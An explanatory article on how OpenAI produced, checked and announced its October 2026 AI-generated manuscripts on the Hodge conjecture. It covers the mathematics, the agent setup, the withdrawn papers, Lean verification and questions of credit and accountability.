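# How OpenAI generated and announced its October 2026 results on the Hodge conjecture

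## The Hodge conjecture and the part of it OpenAI addressed

The Hodge conjecture is an unsolved problem in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes described by polynomial equations. It proposes a test for which topological features of such a shape come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

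On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. At least four dealt with the Hodge conjecture, each for a particular class of shapes rather than in full. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the four because of a sign error. It left up the fourth, which proves the conjecture for abelian varieties with complex multiplication, a class of unusually symmetric shapes.

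The general conjecture remains open. *Rigidity, flexibility, and a sign error* (Lekili and Sheridan, 2026), a note of 25 November on the withdrawn papers, still states it as a conjecture. *Hodge cycles of Klein hypersurfaces* (Pastrana and Villaflor, 2026), from the same month, proves it for one family of hypersurfaces.

### The statement and its dates

The Hodge conjecture, as Lekili and Sheridan state it, is that on every smooth complex projective variety X, every rational cohomology class of degree 2p and type (p,p) is a rational linear combination of classes of algebraic cycles.

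A complex projective variety is the set of solutions to some polynomial equations in complex projective space. A smooth variety has no corners or self-crossings. Each complex dimension counts as two real ones, so a smooth complex curve is topologically a surface.

One can picture a rational cohomology class of degree k as a rule that assigns a rational number to every closed k-dimensional piece of X (a loop when k is 1, a closed surface when k is 2), where the number doesn't change as the piece slides around without tearing. A subvariety Z, meaning a smaller variety inside X, gives such a rule by assigning to each piece the number of times it crosses Z, counted with signs. If Z has p complex dimensions fewer than X, the pieces that meet it in isolated points have 2p real dimensions, so the class of Z has degree 2p. An algebraic cycle is a formal sum of subvarieties with coefficients, such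 as 3Z₁ − ½Z₂, and its class is the same sum of their classes.

Everything so far is topology, but the type of a class depends on the complex structure. A differential form can represent any cohomology class with complex coefficients, and in local coordinates z₁, z₂ and so on, its terms are products of the symbols dz and their complex conjugates dz̄. A class has type (p,q) if a form with p factors of dz and q factors of dz̄ in each term represents it. The class of a subvariety always has p = q, because a subvariety of complex dimension m has only m independent dz and m independent dz̄, so any form without exactly m of each integrates to zero over it.

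A Hodge class is a rational cohomology class of type (p,p). The class of every algebraic cycle is a Hodge class. The Hodge conjecture states the converse, that every Hodge class is a rational linear combination of classes of algebraic cycles.

W. V. D. Hodge arrived at the problem through his work in the 1930s and presented it at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1950. "Century-old" is therefore a loose description of the conjecture, though it does fit a theorem that Solomon Lefschetz published in 1924, which covers the case p = 1 and gave Hodge some of his motivation.

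Hodge first posed the conjecture with integer coefficients. Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch showed in 1961 that this version is false. *On the integral Tate conjecture for abelian varieties* (Milne 2025) reports a proof by Engel and colleagues that it fails even for very general abelian varieties. The prize problem also allows rational coefficients, so the word "rational" in the title of an OpenAI manuscript doesn't mean that the manuscript addresses a weaker version.

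### A product of two elliptic curves

An abelian variety is a complex torus that polynomial equations can describe. A one-dimensional abelian variety is an elliptic curve, which is the complex plane with two points treated as the same whenever they differ by m + nτ, where τ is a fixed non-real complex number and m and n are integers. Points on the curve can be added, so multiplication by an integer maps the curve to itself. For most τ, integers are the only complex numbers for which this is true.

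The choice τ = i is an exception. The lattice is then Z[i], the complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are integers, and multiplying by i maps this lattice to itself. The curve E = C/Z[i] therefore has an extra map to itself, called complex multiplication, or CM.

The effect on Hodge classes shows up on the surface E × E. A point on the first copy of E can be written as z = x₁ + τy₁ and a point on the second as w = x₂ + τy₂, with real coordinates x and y. The rational classes of degree 2 form a six-dimensional space, with one basis element for each pair drawn from dx₁, dy₁, dx₂ and dy₂. Over the complex numbers, this space splits into one dimension of type (2,0), spanned by dz∧dw, one of type (0,2), spanned by its conjugate, and four of type (1,1). The number of independent rational classes in the (1,1) part depends on τ.

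Three lie there for any τ: dx₁∧dy₁, dx₂∧dy₂ and dx₁∧dy₂ + dx₂∧dy₁. The fourth candidate is

dx₁∧dx₂ + Re(τ)(dx₁∧dy₂ − dx₂∧dy₁) + |τ|² dy₁∧dy₂,

where Re(τ) is the real part of τ. It yields a rational class only if Re(τ) and |τ|² are both rational numbers. Since τ solves the equation t² − 2Re(τ)t + |τ|² = 0, this amounts to saying that τ is a root of a quadratic equation with rational coefficients, and that is exactly the condition for an elliptic curve to have CM. For τ = i the fourth class is just dx₁∧dx₂ + dy₁∧dy₂. So E × E has four independent Hodge classes of type (1,1), against three when the elliptic curve has no CM.

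Lefschetz's theorem shows that all four classes are algebraic, and here the curves can be given explicitly: E × {0}, {0} × E, the diagonal of points (z, z), and the graph of points (z, iz). Each curve can be translated off itself, so its self-intersection number is 0. Any two of them meet once, except that the diagonal and the graph meet twice, at z = 0 and z = (1+i)/2. The matrix of intersection numbers has determinant −4, which is not zero, so the four classes are independent and span the space of Hodge classes. Without CM, the graph would not exist and there would be only three independent Hodge classes.

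### Where divisors run out

A divisor is a combination of subvarieties whose complex dimension is one less than that of the surrounding space. By Lefschetz's theorem, every Hodge class of type (1,1) is the class of a divisor. Intersecting divisors produces smaller subvarieties, whose classes are products of the divisor classes. If these products generate all the Hodge classes on a variety, the conjecture holds for that variety. This is the case for products of elliptic curves, sufficiently general abelian varieties, and simple abelian varieties of prime dimension. An abelian variety is simple if it contains no smaller abelian variety other than a point.

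According to Cao's historical essay *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture*, David Mumford and John Tate hoped in the 1960s to extend this more widely. Then Mumford found a four-dimensional abelian variety with Hodge classes of type (2,2) that are not combinations of products of divisors. His example had complex multiplication (CM). For an abelian variety of dimension g, this means that the maps from the variety to itself, with rational coefficients allowed, include a product of fields of total dimension 2g, the largest possible. For a simple fourfold with CM, this product is a single number field of degree eight.

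Tate told André Weil about the example in 1965, and Weil soon saw that far less symmetry was enough. He assumed only that an imaginary quadratic field K, such as the numbers a + bi with a and b rational, acts on an abelian fourfold. The fourfold's cohomology of degree 1 has eight dimensions over the rational numbers, and therefore four over K. Multiplying four independent classes over K gives a space inside the cohomology of degree 4 that has one dimension over K and two over the rationals.

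With complex coefficients, the classes of degree 1 split into two groups of four, according to whether the element i of K acts on them as i or as −i. Each new product multiplies together the four classes in one group. If each group has two classes of type (1,0) and two of type (0,1), the products have type (2,2), and every class in the two-dimensional space is a Hodge class. A three-to-one split would give type (3,1) and no Hodge classes. The same construction works in any even dimension, and mathematicians call the resulting classes Weil classes.

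Weil doubted that these classes came from subvarieties, because linear algebra and symmetry produce them without using any subvariety. According to Cao, he left it to Tate and Mumford to exhibit the cycles, adding "I incline to disbelieve it", and tried without success to show that there were none. He later wrote that a counterexample would be a service to geometers. Cao's essay, from September 2026, opens with a rumour that OpenAI might have found one, but the manuscripts that appeared in October argued for the conjecture.

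James Milne has remarked, in a comment that Cao relates, that abelian varieties should have been among the easier cases of the Hodge conjecture. For decades, mathematicians could not settle the conjecture for the Weil classes on these varieties, and this failure weakened confidence in the whole conjecture. Pierre Deligne provided some evidence for it by proving that all Hodge classes on abelian varieties are "absolutely Hodge". Roughly, this means that they remain Hodge classes when one applies any field automorphism of the complex numbers to the defining equations. The class of an algebraic cycle must have this property, so Deligne proved a necessary condition for the conjecture, but his proof does not produce any cycles.

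### What mathematicians had proved before October 2026

Lefschetz's theorem and a duality between low and high degrees together prove the conjecture for every variety of dimension three or less. The first difficult case is classes of type (2,2) on varieties of dimension four, and Mumford's example belongs to this case.

This difficulty has been resolved for abelian fourfolds. Ben Moonen and Yuri Zarhin showed in 1999 that the exceptional cases come from imaginary quadratic fields, as in Weil's construction, and Eyal Markman then proved that the Weil classes on fourfolds are algebraic. *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture* (Li, 2026) credits Markman with the Hodge conjecture for every abelian fourfold. *The Hodge conjecture for Weil fourfolds with discriminant 1 via singular OG6-varieties* (Floccari and Fu, 2025) gave a new proof for Weil fourfolds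 whose discriminant, a numerical invariant, equals 1.

Li's own theorem, from September 2026, is the nearest human precursor to OpenAI's CM paper among these results. It covers every power A × A × … × A of a fourfold A with CM. Powers matter because they can carry Hodge classes that do not come from a single copy. Li shows that when A is simple, either divisors generate all the Hodge classes on all its powers, or exactly one imaginary quadratic field inside the CM field of degree eight accounts for the missing classes. In the second case, Markman's theorem shows that the Weil classes from that quadratic field are algebraic. Li's theorem covers only fourfolds and their powers, whereas the CM paper has no limit on dimension.

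Progress was patchier outside abelian varieties. Hyper-Kähler varieties are the higher-dimensional relatives of K3 surfaces, a type of complex surface that includes the smooth surfaces of degree four in projective three-space. Before October, the full conjecture was known for only two complete deformation types of hyper-Kähler varieties, the generalized Kummer types in dimensions four and six. In *On the Hodge conjecture for hyper-Kähler varieties of generalized Kummer type*, posted in October, Floccari and Fu (2026) extended this to every dimension divisible by four. They obtained their results without AI and mention that Xueqing Wen and Yaoxiong Wen had told them of an extension to all dimensions, obtained using AI.

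Since the 1970s, mathematicians have tested the conjecture on Fermat varieties, which have equations of the form x₀ᵈ + x₁ᵈ + … = 0, because the varieties' many symmetries reduce the search for Hodge classes to arithmetic with remainders. Tetsuji Shioda's work covered degrees d up to 20 in every dimension, Noboru Aoki's covered prime powers and their doubles, and a computer-assisted check by da Silva added d = 21. In *Lengths of Hodge characters in Fermat varieties* (September 2026), Miranda, Movasati and colleagues proved the conjecture for every degree below 65 except 44, 51 and 52. The smallest case they left open was the sixfold of degree 44.

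### The four papers

OpenAI sorted the papers it released into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The Hodge papers are in group 032. Lekili and Sheridan list the titles of the three that OpenAI withdrew.

| Paper | What it set out to prove | After 7 October |
|---|---|---|
| The CM paper | Every Hodge class on every complex abelian variety with CM is algebraic | Still up |
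| *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds* | The Weil classes on certain abelian varieties of dimension eight are algebraic | Withdrawn |
| *Algebraicity of Kuga-Satake correspondences for K3 surfaces* | An algebraic cycle realises the known link between a K3 surface and an abelian variety | Withdrawn |
| *The rational Hodge conjecture for products of K3 surfaces* | Every Hodge class on a product of K3 surfaces is algebraic | Withdrawn |

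"Split" is a condition on a hermitian form that comes with the action of the quadratic field. On an eightfold the Weil classes have type (4,4), so Lefschetz's theorem does not cover them. The Kuga–Satake construction attaches an abelian variety to each K3 surface and embeds the surface's degree-2 cohomology in the cohomology of the abelian variety times itself. The embedding corresponds to a Hodge class, so the conjecture predicts that it comes from an algebraic cycle. The conjecture holds for a single K3 surface because the surface has dimension two, but a product of two K3 surfaces has dimension four and has Hodge classes of type (2,2) that relate one surface to the other.

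The three withdrawn papers all relied on homological mirror symmetry and failed at the same step. This failure does not disprove the three statements, which are open again except in any cases that other theorems cover.

The surviving paper concerns a narrower class of shapes than the prize problem, but other mathematicians had already worked out what else would follow from the Hodge conjecture for that class. In *The Tate and Standard Conjectures for Certain Abelian Varieties*, Milne (2022) recalls his earlier theorem that the Hodge conjecture for all CM abelian varieties implies two other well-known conjectures about algebraic cycles, the Tate conjecture and the standard conjectures, for abelian varieties over finite fields. In *Hodge structures of CM-type*, Abdulali (2006) gives a short proof of Hazama's theorem that the Hodge conjecture for all CM abelian varieties also implies a stronger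 statement, the general Hodge conjecture, for those CM varieties.

A proof for all CM abelian varieties should also settle the conjecture for Fermat varieties in every remaining degree, including 44, because their cohomology comes from that of Fermat curves, and the abelian varieties attached to those curves have CM. Pastrana and Villaflor nevertheless wrote in November that the Fermat case "still remains widely open", which looks out of date given the CM paper.

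On 28 November 2026, Век published a Russian news article, *Математики не всегда понимают доказательства, которые находит ИИ* ("Mathematicians do not always understand the proofs that AI finds"), that used the CM result as its example of a proof that specialists may be unable to check or follow.

### What Lean checks

Software can take over part of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model writes definitions, a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, regardless of who wrote the code or how long it is. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the post that announced the October release, OpenAI said it was sharing Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to come. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share of results with a complete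 Lean proof at 42% on 10 October. OpenAI cautioned in the repository's README that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", a line that appears in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a web catalogue of part of the release.

A full Lean proof would rule out an error like the one in the withdrawn papers, because Lean would reject the faulty step unless the code assumed the faulty claim as an axiom. But Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians had in mind. Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean requires coded definitions of a smooth projective variety, its cohomology, and what it means for a class to have type (p,p). If a mistake in the last definition meant that only the zero class qualified, the coded conjecture would have a one-line proof, and Lean would accept it. Spencer, writing about an earlier OpenAI proof in *ai solves 50 year old maths problem*,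 describes the human task as shrinking from checking every step to checking "the fine print". Leech and colleagues reported that four days after the October results were published, no one had confirmed that the coded statements matched the original problems.

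## The model and how it was run

OpenAI first publicly mentioned the model that wrote the Hodge papers in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a post dated 8 September 2026. The post announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. OpenAI attributed the proof to an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". It was already selling GPT‑6 Astra to the public. In October, it attributed the Hodge results to an "internal frontier model" and linked those words to the September post. OpenAI didn't give the model's name or version number in either announcement.

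### Training, names and release

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and was still training it on 8 September. During the Navier–Stokes work, staff switched the agents to a version that had been trained further. "The internal model" therefore refers to a series of versions from one training run, and the version that wrote the Hodge papers may well have been stronger than the one OpenAI described in September.

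OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data in either post. Its only remark about data came during a dispute over credit for related work, when it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from two outside researchers' use of its products had helped to improve its models.

The name "Aeon" is a guess by outsiders, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI杀疯了！五天内再破千禧年数学难题，霍奇猜想也要被攻破了？* ("OpenAI goes wild: another Millennium problem cracked within five days, and is the Hodge conjecture about to fall too?"), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The article also says OpenAI finished training the model about two weeks earlier, which contradicts the company's statement that training was still continuing, so the article's account of the model deserves little weight. The Information, a technology news outlet, has reported on a pretrained OpenAI model called "Doug". Pretraining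 is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A company can build several finished models on one pretrained model, so even if the report is accurate, "Doug" may be the name of the base model rather than the system that wrote the proofs. OpenAI uses neither name in its two posts.

On 6 October OpenAI said it was working to "responsibly release" the model. At that point nobody outside the company could run it on a problem of their own.

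### From a problem to a manuscript

TechSpot reported that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt. An agent is a running copy of the model that works on a task in many steps and can use tools, for instance to run code. The model wrote up each result in one or more manuscripts, and the 372 result families contain 722 manuscripts in total.

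Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, writes "most results", while Slashdot writes "almost all". The difference matters to anyone asking about one particular family, because "most" of 372 could leave well over a hundred exceptions. OpenAI names at least one exception, a theorem that rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues, who write for the research site Paradigm 3, infer from this that the theorem needed far more computing than the others.

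A single prompt is also limited evidence of the model's independence, because a prompt can be anything from one sentence to a ten-page plan of attack that includes the key lemma. One agent's success doesn't mean there was only one attempt, since OpenAI could have set fifty agents to work separately on the same problem and kept the manuscript of the one that succeeded.

The day after the release, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, asked in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* whether the model had produced each proof in one go, with Lean verifying it afterwards, or through an iterative process. The question is reasonable, because under the single-prompt rule an agent can still go back and forth with Lean many times. His complaint that "we know nothing about the failure rate" is less fair, since OpenAI had given the number of problems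 it attempted, which yields at least a crude rate. It is still unknown how often the model wrote a convincing but false proof that never reached the repository.

OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot that reasons at length before answering. Leech and colleagues convert this to 1 million to 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), at a cost of $100 to $1,000. They stress that the conversion is very rough.

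The October model doesn't seem to have needed much more spending per result than OpenAI's earlier work. In August the company published ten results from an internal version of Astra, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the price of the tokens needed to find all ten at about $2,000, or $200 each. OpenAI based that estimate on a different model's public prices, so only the order of magnitude is comparable.

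The average covers only results, and about nine in ten problems produced none. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, using the same conversion.

### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI had used the model very differently a month before. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set agents to work on all the open ones and a few others. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. Different groups received different variants of a problem. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the motion of a fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

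Staff also steered the work as it progressed. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found a breakdown. OpenAI concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and included the Euler result in their prompts. Later, staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group, and shared them with the groups in follow-up prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts.

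The model produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT‑6 Astra, an older model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT‑6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. That fits the "millions of dollars" OpenAI executives cited on a call with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

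| | Navier–Stokes proof, September | Average result, October |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 10,000 at once | Almost always one |
| Prompts | Several variants, then follow-ups with other groups' findings | Almost always one |
| Output tokens | About 130 billion | 1 to 20 million (Leech and colleagues' estimate) |
| Cost | About $6.5 million at GPT‑6 Astra prices | $100 to $1,000 (Leech and colleagues' estimate) |

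Leech and colleagues conclude from the three-hour average that OpenAI did not use swarms of 10,000 agents for the October results. Their conclusion holds even for a single result, because one run on the scale of Navier–Stokes would add about 350 million tokens to the average across the 372 results, and their upper estimate of that average is 20 million.

Smaller teams are harder to rule out. If the 100 agents on the Euler problem wrote at the same pace as the Navier–Stokes agents, they used about 700 million tokens. One run of that size would raise the average over 372 results by only about 2 million tokens, so the average could include a few such runs without anyone noticing. OpenAI may also have left its exceptions out of the average, in which case nothing can be inferred about them from it.

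### The success rate

The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9% if partial progress is counted. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classified 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as settled in special cases. The fully solved problems number about 234, or 6% of those OpenAI posed.

The Hodge family is a success only on the looser count, because the CM paper settles the conjecture for just one class of varieties. The withdrawals don't necessarily change the total, since a family still counts if one of its papers survives.

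An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%, and Leech and colleagues remark on the drop. On 4,000 problems, 45% would have meant 1,800 results. The model probably didn't get worse, since OpenAI said its performance was still improving with training. It's more likely that the two percentages measure different things, because a success rate depends heavily on who chose the problems and what counts as solving one. A list of 4,000 open problems is also bound to include many on which nobody has made any progress. Without the list behind the 45%, it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from harder problems and how much from stricter counting.

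The model's success rate varied with the choice of problems even within the October release. The results include 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is 18%, twice the overall rate, and the true success rate is higher if OpenAI did not try all 500. The model may do better on famous problems because mathematicians have written so much about them, or OpenAI may have made more attempts at them.

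### The work on the Hodge conjecture

The Hodge conjecture was still open on 1 September, so it was among the Millennium problems that OpenAI gave its agents that day. The agents may not have had long to work on it before staff began moving them to Navier–Stokes, but 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens went to other problems, including the Hodge conjecture. The model's first attempt at the conjecture was therefore made by a team of agents and aimed at the full statement.

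Progress seems to have followed quickly. 华尔街见闻 reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed substantial progress on a second Millennium problem within the previous five days, and identified the problem as the Hodge conjecture. The earliest known date on a Hodge manuscript is soon afterwards, 18 September. It appears in the web address of the withdrawn paper on split abelian eightfolds, which Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) links to. The other two withdrawn papers are reportedly dated 3 and 4 October. The model must have produced the CM paper in the 39 days between the start of training on 28 August and the release on 6 October.

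Some of the dates on the manuscripts may record when they were written up or revised, rather than when the model found the argument. Another manuscript in the repository, on elliptic curves, has 7 October in its address, one day after the release.

Even so, the dates of the withdrawn papers are hard to reconcile with the standard procedure. Retraction Watch explains that two of the three used a construction that depended on the other. If the dates are roughly right, the model wrote the eightfolds paper first and the two that build on it about two weeks later. A single agent with one prompt and three hours of computing could not have done all that. Each paper could still have had its own agent and prompt, with the earlier manuscript attached for the later two, and OpenAI might reasonably describe that as one agent and one prompt per result. In that case, a person or an automated system chose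 which manuscript to attach and what to ask for next.

The CM paper could plausibly have come about in at least two ways. Agents working on the full conjecture in September may have fallen back on a case they could prove. Or OpenAI may have posed the CM case separately, as one of the 4,000 problems, and a single agent may have solved it in a few hours.

The second history would be stronger evidence of what one agent can do alone, but people would deserve more of the credit for the question. The CM case is a well-chosen target because of what Milne had already shown would follow from it. A prompt that asked for exactly this case would have given the model expert judgement about where to look. In the first history, the model would have chosen the case itself.

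OpenAI describes its procedure, including the exception for the zeta function, in the section of the repository's README on how it produced the results. Readers can start there to check whether the Hodge family was another exception. The phrase "almost all" doesn't settle this for any single family, especially one whose subject had already been through a multi-agent run.

### Prompts and summaries

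The prompt for the CM paper would be the best evidence for deciding between these histories. OpenAI published prompts for ten of the 372 results, along with an account of the model's reasoning for each of the ten. It does not name the ten in its announcement, and we can't assume that family 032 is among them just because the Hodge conjecture is famous. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had released the model's narration of its thinking for every solution, but there were only ten.

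Leech and colleagues also object to OpenAI calling these accounts reasoning traces. A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes to itself while it works. They argue that OpenAI instead published compressed summaries of the model's attempts, and they call the label spurious. OpenAI's own announcement describes the accounts as "summaries of the model's reasoning", so the company agrees that they are summaries.

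A summary is less useful than a full trace for finding out where an idea came from, because it can leave out the reading and the dead ends and so make the work look more direct than it was. The agents in September could read a stored copy of the internet and run code. If the Hodge agents had the same tools, a full trace would show which papers they opened, which approaches they abandoned, and whether they started from Markman's theorem on Weil classes or came to it late. A mathematician's published paper has the same defect, but readers can ask the mathematician how the proof was found.

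Anyone can still check the argument in the CM paper without knowing how many agents worked on it. Repeating the work would require the prompt, the same tools and the right version of the model, which OpenAI was still training while it ran the September effort.

A public release would solve only part of this problem. Mathematicians could give the model the ten published prompts and see how often one agent succeeds, which would directly test the single-prompt claim. But the October manuscripts are now on the internet, so a later version of the model may have been trained on them or could look them up. If it proved the CM theorem in three hours, that would be weak evidence about how the first proof came about. New problems would be a better test, ideally ones that mathematicians choose and whose solutions nobody has posted.

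## What OpenAI's own mathematicians did

According to Constantin's news article *OpenAI maths release* (2026), OpenAI lists two exceptions in the repository to its standard procedure of one agent and one prompt: the proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties and the theorem on the zeros of the zeta function. A person edited the zeta paper to make it more readable. Constantin doesn't explain what was different about the CM paper.

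The difference could be minor, such as an employee tidying the prose, in which case the proof is still entirely the model's. But staff could also have run a team of agents for days and passed findings between them, as they did for Navier–Stokes. Or a mathematician could have suggested the approach, and would then deserve part of the credit. A team of agents seems most likely, because OpenAI had already set teams to work on the full conjecture in September. It is now less likely that a single agent proved the theorem in about three hours.

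### Choosing the problems and the results

OpenAI signed the October announcement as a company, and did not name any employees in it or say who chose the problems, wrote the prompts, selected the successful runs, checked the proofs or stated the theorems in Lean. Readers have to infer the staff's role in these steps from the manuscripts and the company's earlier releases.

Researchers made at least one publicly known choice about the Hodge conjecture when they decided in September to aim agents at every open Millennium problem. The list of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI used to evaluate the model is weaker evidence of human choice. Staff could have assembled it from existing collections or asked a model to compile it, and a list that long requires little judgement about any single entry.

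Sorting the output takes more judgement. OpenAI described this step openly in February, when it ran an internal model on the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that staff suggested retries, passed on feedback from experts and submitted best attempts "selected by human judgment". This is practical for ten problems, but in October someone or something had to separate 372 results from more than 3,600 failures. Lean could do this wherever the model had produced a complete formal proof. For the other results, another copy of the model most plausibly did the sorting, perhaps with staff looking at the most famous problems.

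OpenAI seems to have done another round of sorting before publication, dropping or merging at least four families after numbering them. The *OpenAI Math Collection*, which keeps OpenAI's numbering, has only 372 families but includes a family 376. The numbers 123 and 163 are missing from otherwise unbroken runs in theoretical computer science and combinatorics. The order also reflects some judgment of importance. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, a famous question in logic, is number 004, right after the zeta theorem, while most of the other logic results are in the 240s. Either a person or a model could have done this sorting.

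### Checking the proofs

OpenAI acknowledged in the README that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification. People could hardly have read all of them carefully. Reading 722 manuscripts at one day each would have taken about 19 people working every day from the start of the model's training to the release, and the zeta paper alone has 199 pages. According to Constantin's article, a mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes told reporters they doubted that OpenAI had properly checked all the results.

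Early corrections suggest the same. Leech and colleagues count three proofs that OpenAI had withdrawn and 14 others it had repaired by 10 October. They reasonably consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics, but mathematicians usually make many of them before publication, after colleagues have read a draft.

Staff could still have read a few important papers closely, and those should have included papers on a Millennium problem. If the dates on the withdrawn papers are right, staff had at most 18 days to check the one on abelian eightfolds and two or three days for each of the others. Either no specialist read these papers carefully, or one did and missed the sign error. The second is quite possible, since the work around a wrong sign in a long calculation can look normal.

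A suitable reader would also have needed an unusual background, covering both algebraic and symplectic geometry. The withdrawn papers used homological mirror symmetry, which translates questions in algebraic geometry into symplectic geometry, a field that grew out of the mathematics of classical mechanics. An algebraic geometer could have followed the argument about Weil classes but might still have had to take the symplectic part on trust.

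Two OpenAI researchers, Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, discussed the company's mathematics on a podcast in April, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. Bubeck is known for work on machine learning theory and optimisation, and Ryu for work on optimisation. Neither specialises in algebraic or symplectic geometry, and there is no public sign that either checked the Hodge papers. OpenAI may employ geometers who did, or it may have relied on the model to check its own work.

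### Exposition, citations and Lean

Human editing for readability was mentioned as a special feature of the zeta paper, so staff probably left the text of most other manuscripts as the model wrote it.

The paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem in theoretical computer science, fits this. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof for much of her career, read it on the evening of the release. In messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She had to ask GPT‑6 Astra what one component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. An editor who understood the proof would have put those claims in one place.

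Moshkovitz also found the citations "often irrelevant and confusing" and complained that the paper invoked earlier work without explaining why it applied. This was one reader's first impression of one paper, which was not about the Hodge conjecture. But OpenAI conceded the general point when it promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

Citations make a paper easier to read, and when a model builds on a living mathematician's theorem, they are also the only acknowledgement that person gets. Critics had already attacked OpenAI in August over how it credited others' work, although one critic quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* accepted that the company's mathematicians had tried to attribute ideas correctly. In October those mathematicians had 722 manuscripts to attend to, compared with ten results before.

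Somebody also has to confirm that the theorem coded in Lean is the intended one. According to *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, about a third of the October results came with formal proofs. This is lower than the 42% that Leech and colleagues counted on 10 October, possibly because OpenAI was still adding proofs. The column also notes that correctly turning a proof into code used to require considerable mathematical expertise. A model can now do most of that work.

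OpenAI seems to have left the review of the coded theorems to AI even in August, when there were far fewer of them. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, notes that a file in the August repository listed twelve main theorems with their Lean names and the axioms they used. Anyone checking the translation could read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The same file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had done the review. If staff did not record a human review of twelve statements, they are unlikely to have reviewed all the Lean statements in October.

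### Who signs and who answers

The October manuscripts list OpenAI as the author and name no people. OpenAI had defended this practice in its August post on the ten earlier results. It argued that people who signed a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" would be hiding what the system did and misrepresenting what human mathematicians do.

This is a good reason not to list an employee as the author of a proof the employee didn't find, but it doesn't justify leaving out the people who checked or edited the paper. A manuscript could credit the model with the argument and still name the mathematician who read section four. Using the company's name also makes it harder to tell who did what, since "OpenAI" covers the model, the staff who ran it and anyone who rewrote its text.

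Anthropic, a rival AI company, lists its model Claude as the author. Anthropic refers to "Claude's paper" in a post about a result on the Riemann zeta function, which raised a long-standing bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to the post, two Anthropic mathematicians studied and validated the paper and wrote a short note on the proof for experts, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it at short notice. Claude also produced a formal proof.

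Listing Claude as an author makes it clearer where the argument came from, but a model can't answer for a mistake as an author normally does. The account of how people checked the argument matters more than the byline. OpenAI could have given a similar account for the Hodge papers without changing their byline, and readers would then have known whether a geometer had seen them.

In August, OpenAI wrote of its papers that "we take responsibility for their correctness", and a spokesperson also accepted responsibility when Scientific American asked. The October announcement contains no such promise. Besides its warning about results without a Lean proof, OpenAI promised only to fix problems quickly and keep every earlier version public.

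OpenAI took responsibility for the Hodge error by withdrawing the papers within a day, but no individual had to answer for it. When a mathematician publishes a false theorem, colleagues trust her next paper a little less, which gives her a reason to check the signs. A company that publishes 722 manuscripts at once has little at stake in any one of them. Readers also have no named person to ask about a doubtful step, which is a problem when the paper is hard to follow and they don't have access to the model.

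### How autonomous the work was

A model can find a proof without human ideas even if people decide what to do with it. In May, Bubeck told The Washington Post that a general OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem without human input. The problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Before the public saw the proof, according to noze, OpenAI sent it privately to independent mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a 19-page companion.

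In August, the model found the ten arguments and wrote the Lean proofs. Staff helped with the Lean code and worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts. By October the company was publishing far more results, and there is little evidence that staff worked on individual manuscripts, apart from the edited zeta paper.

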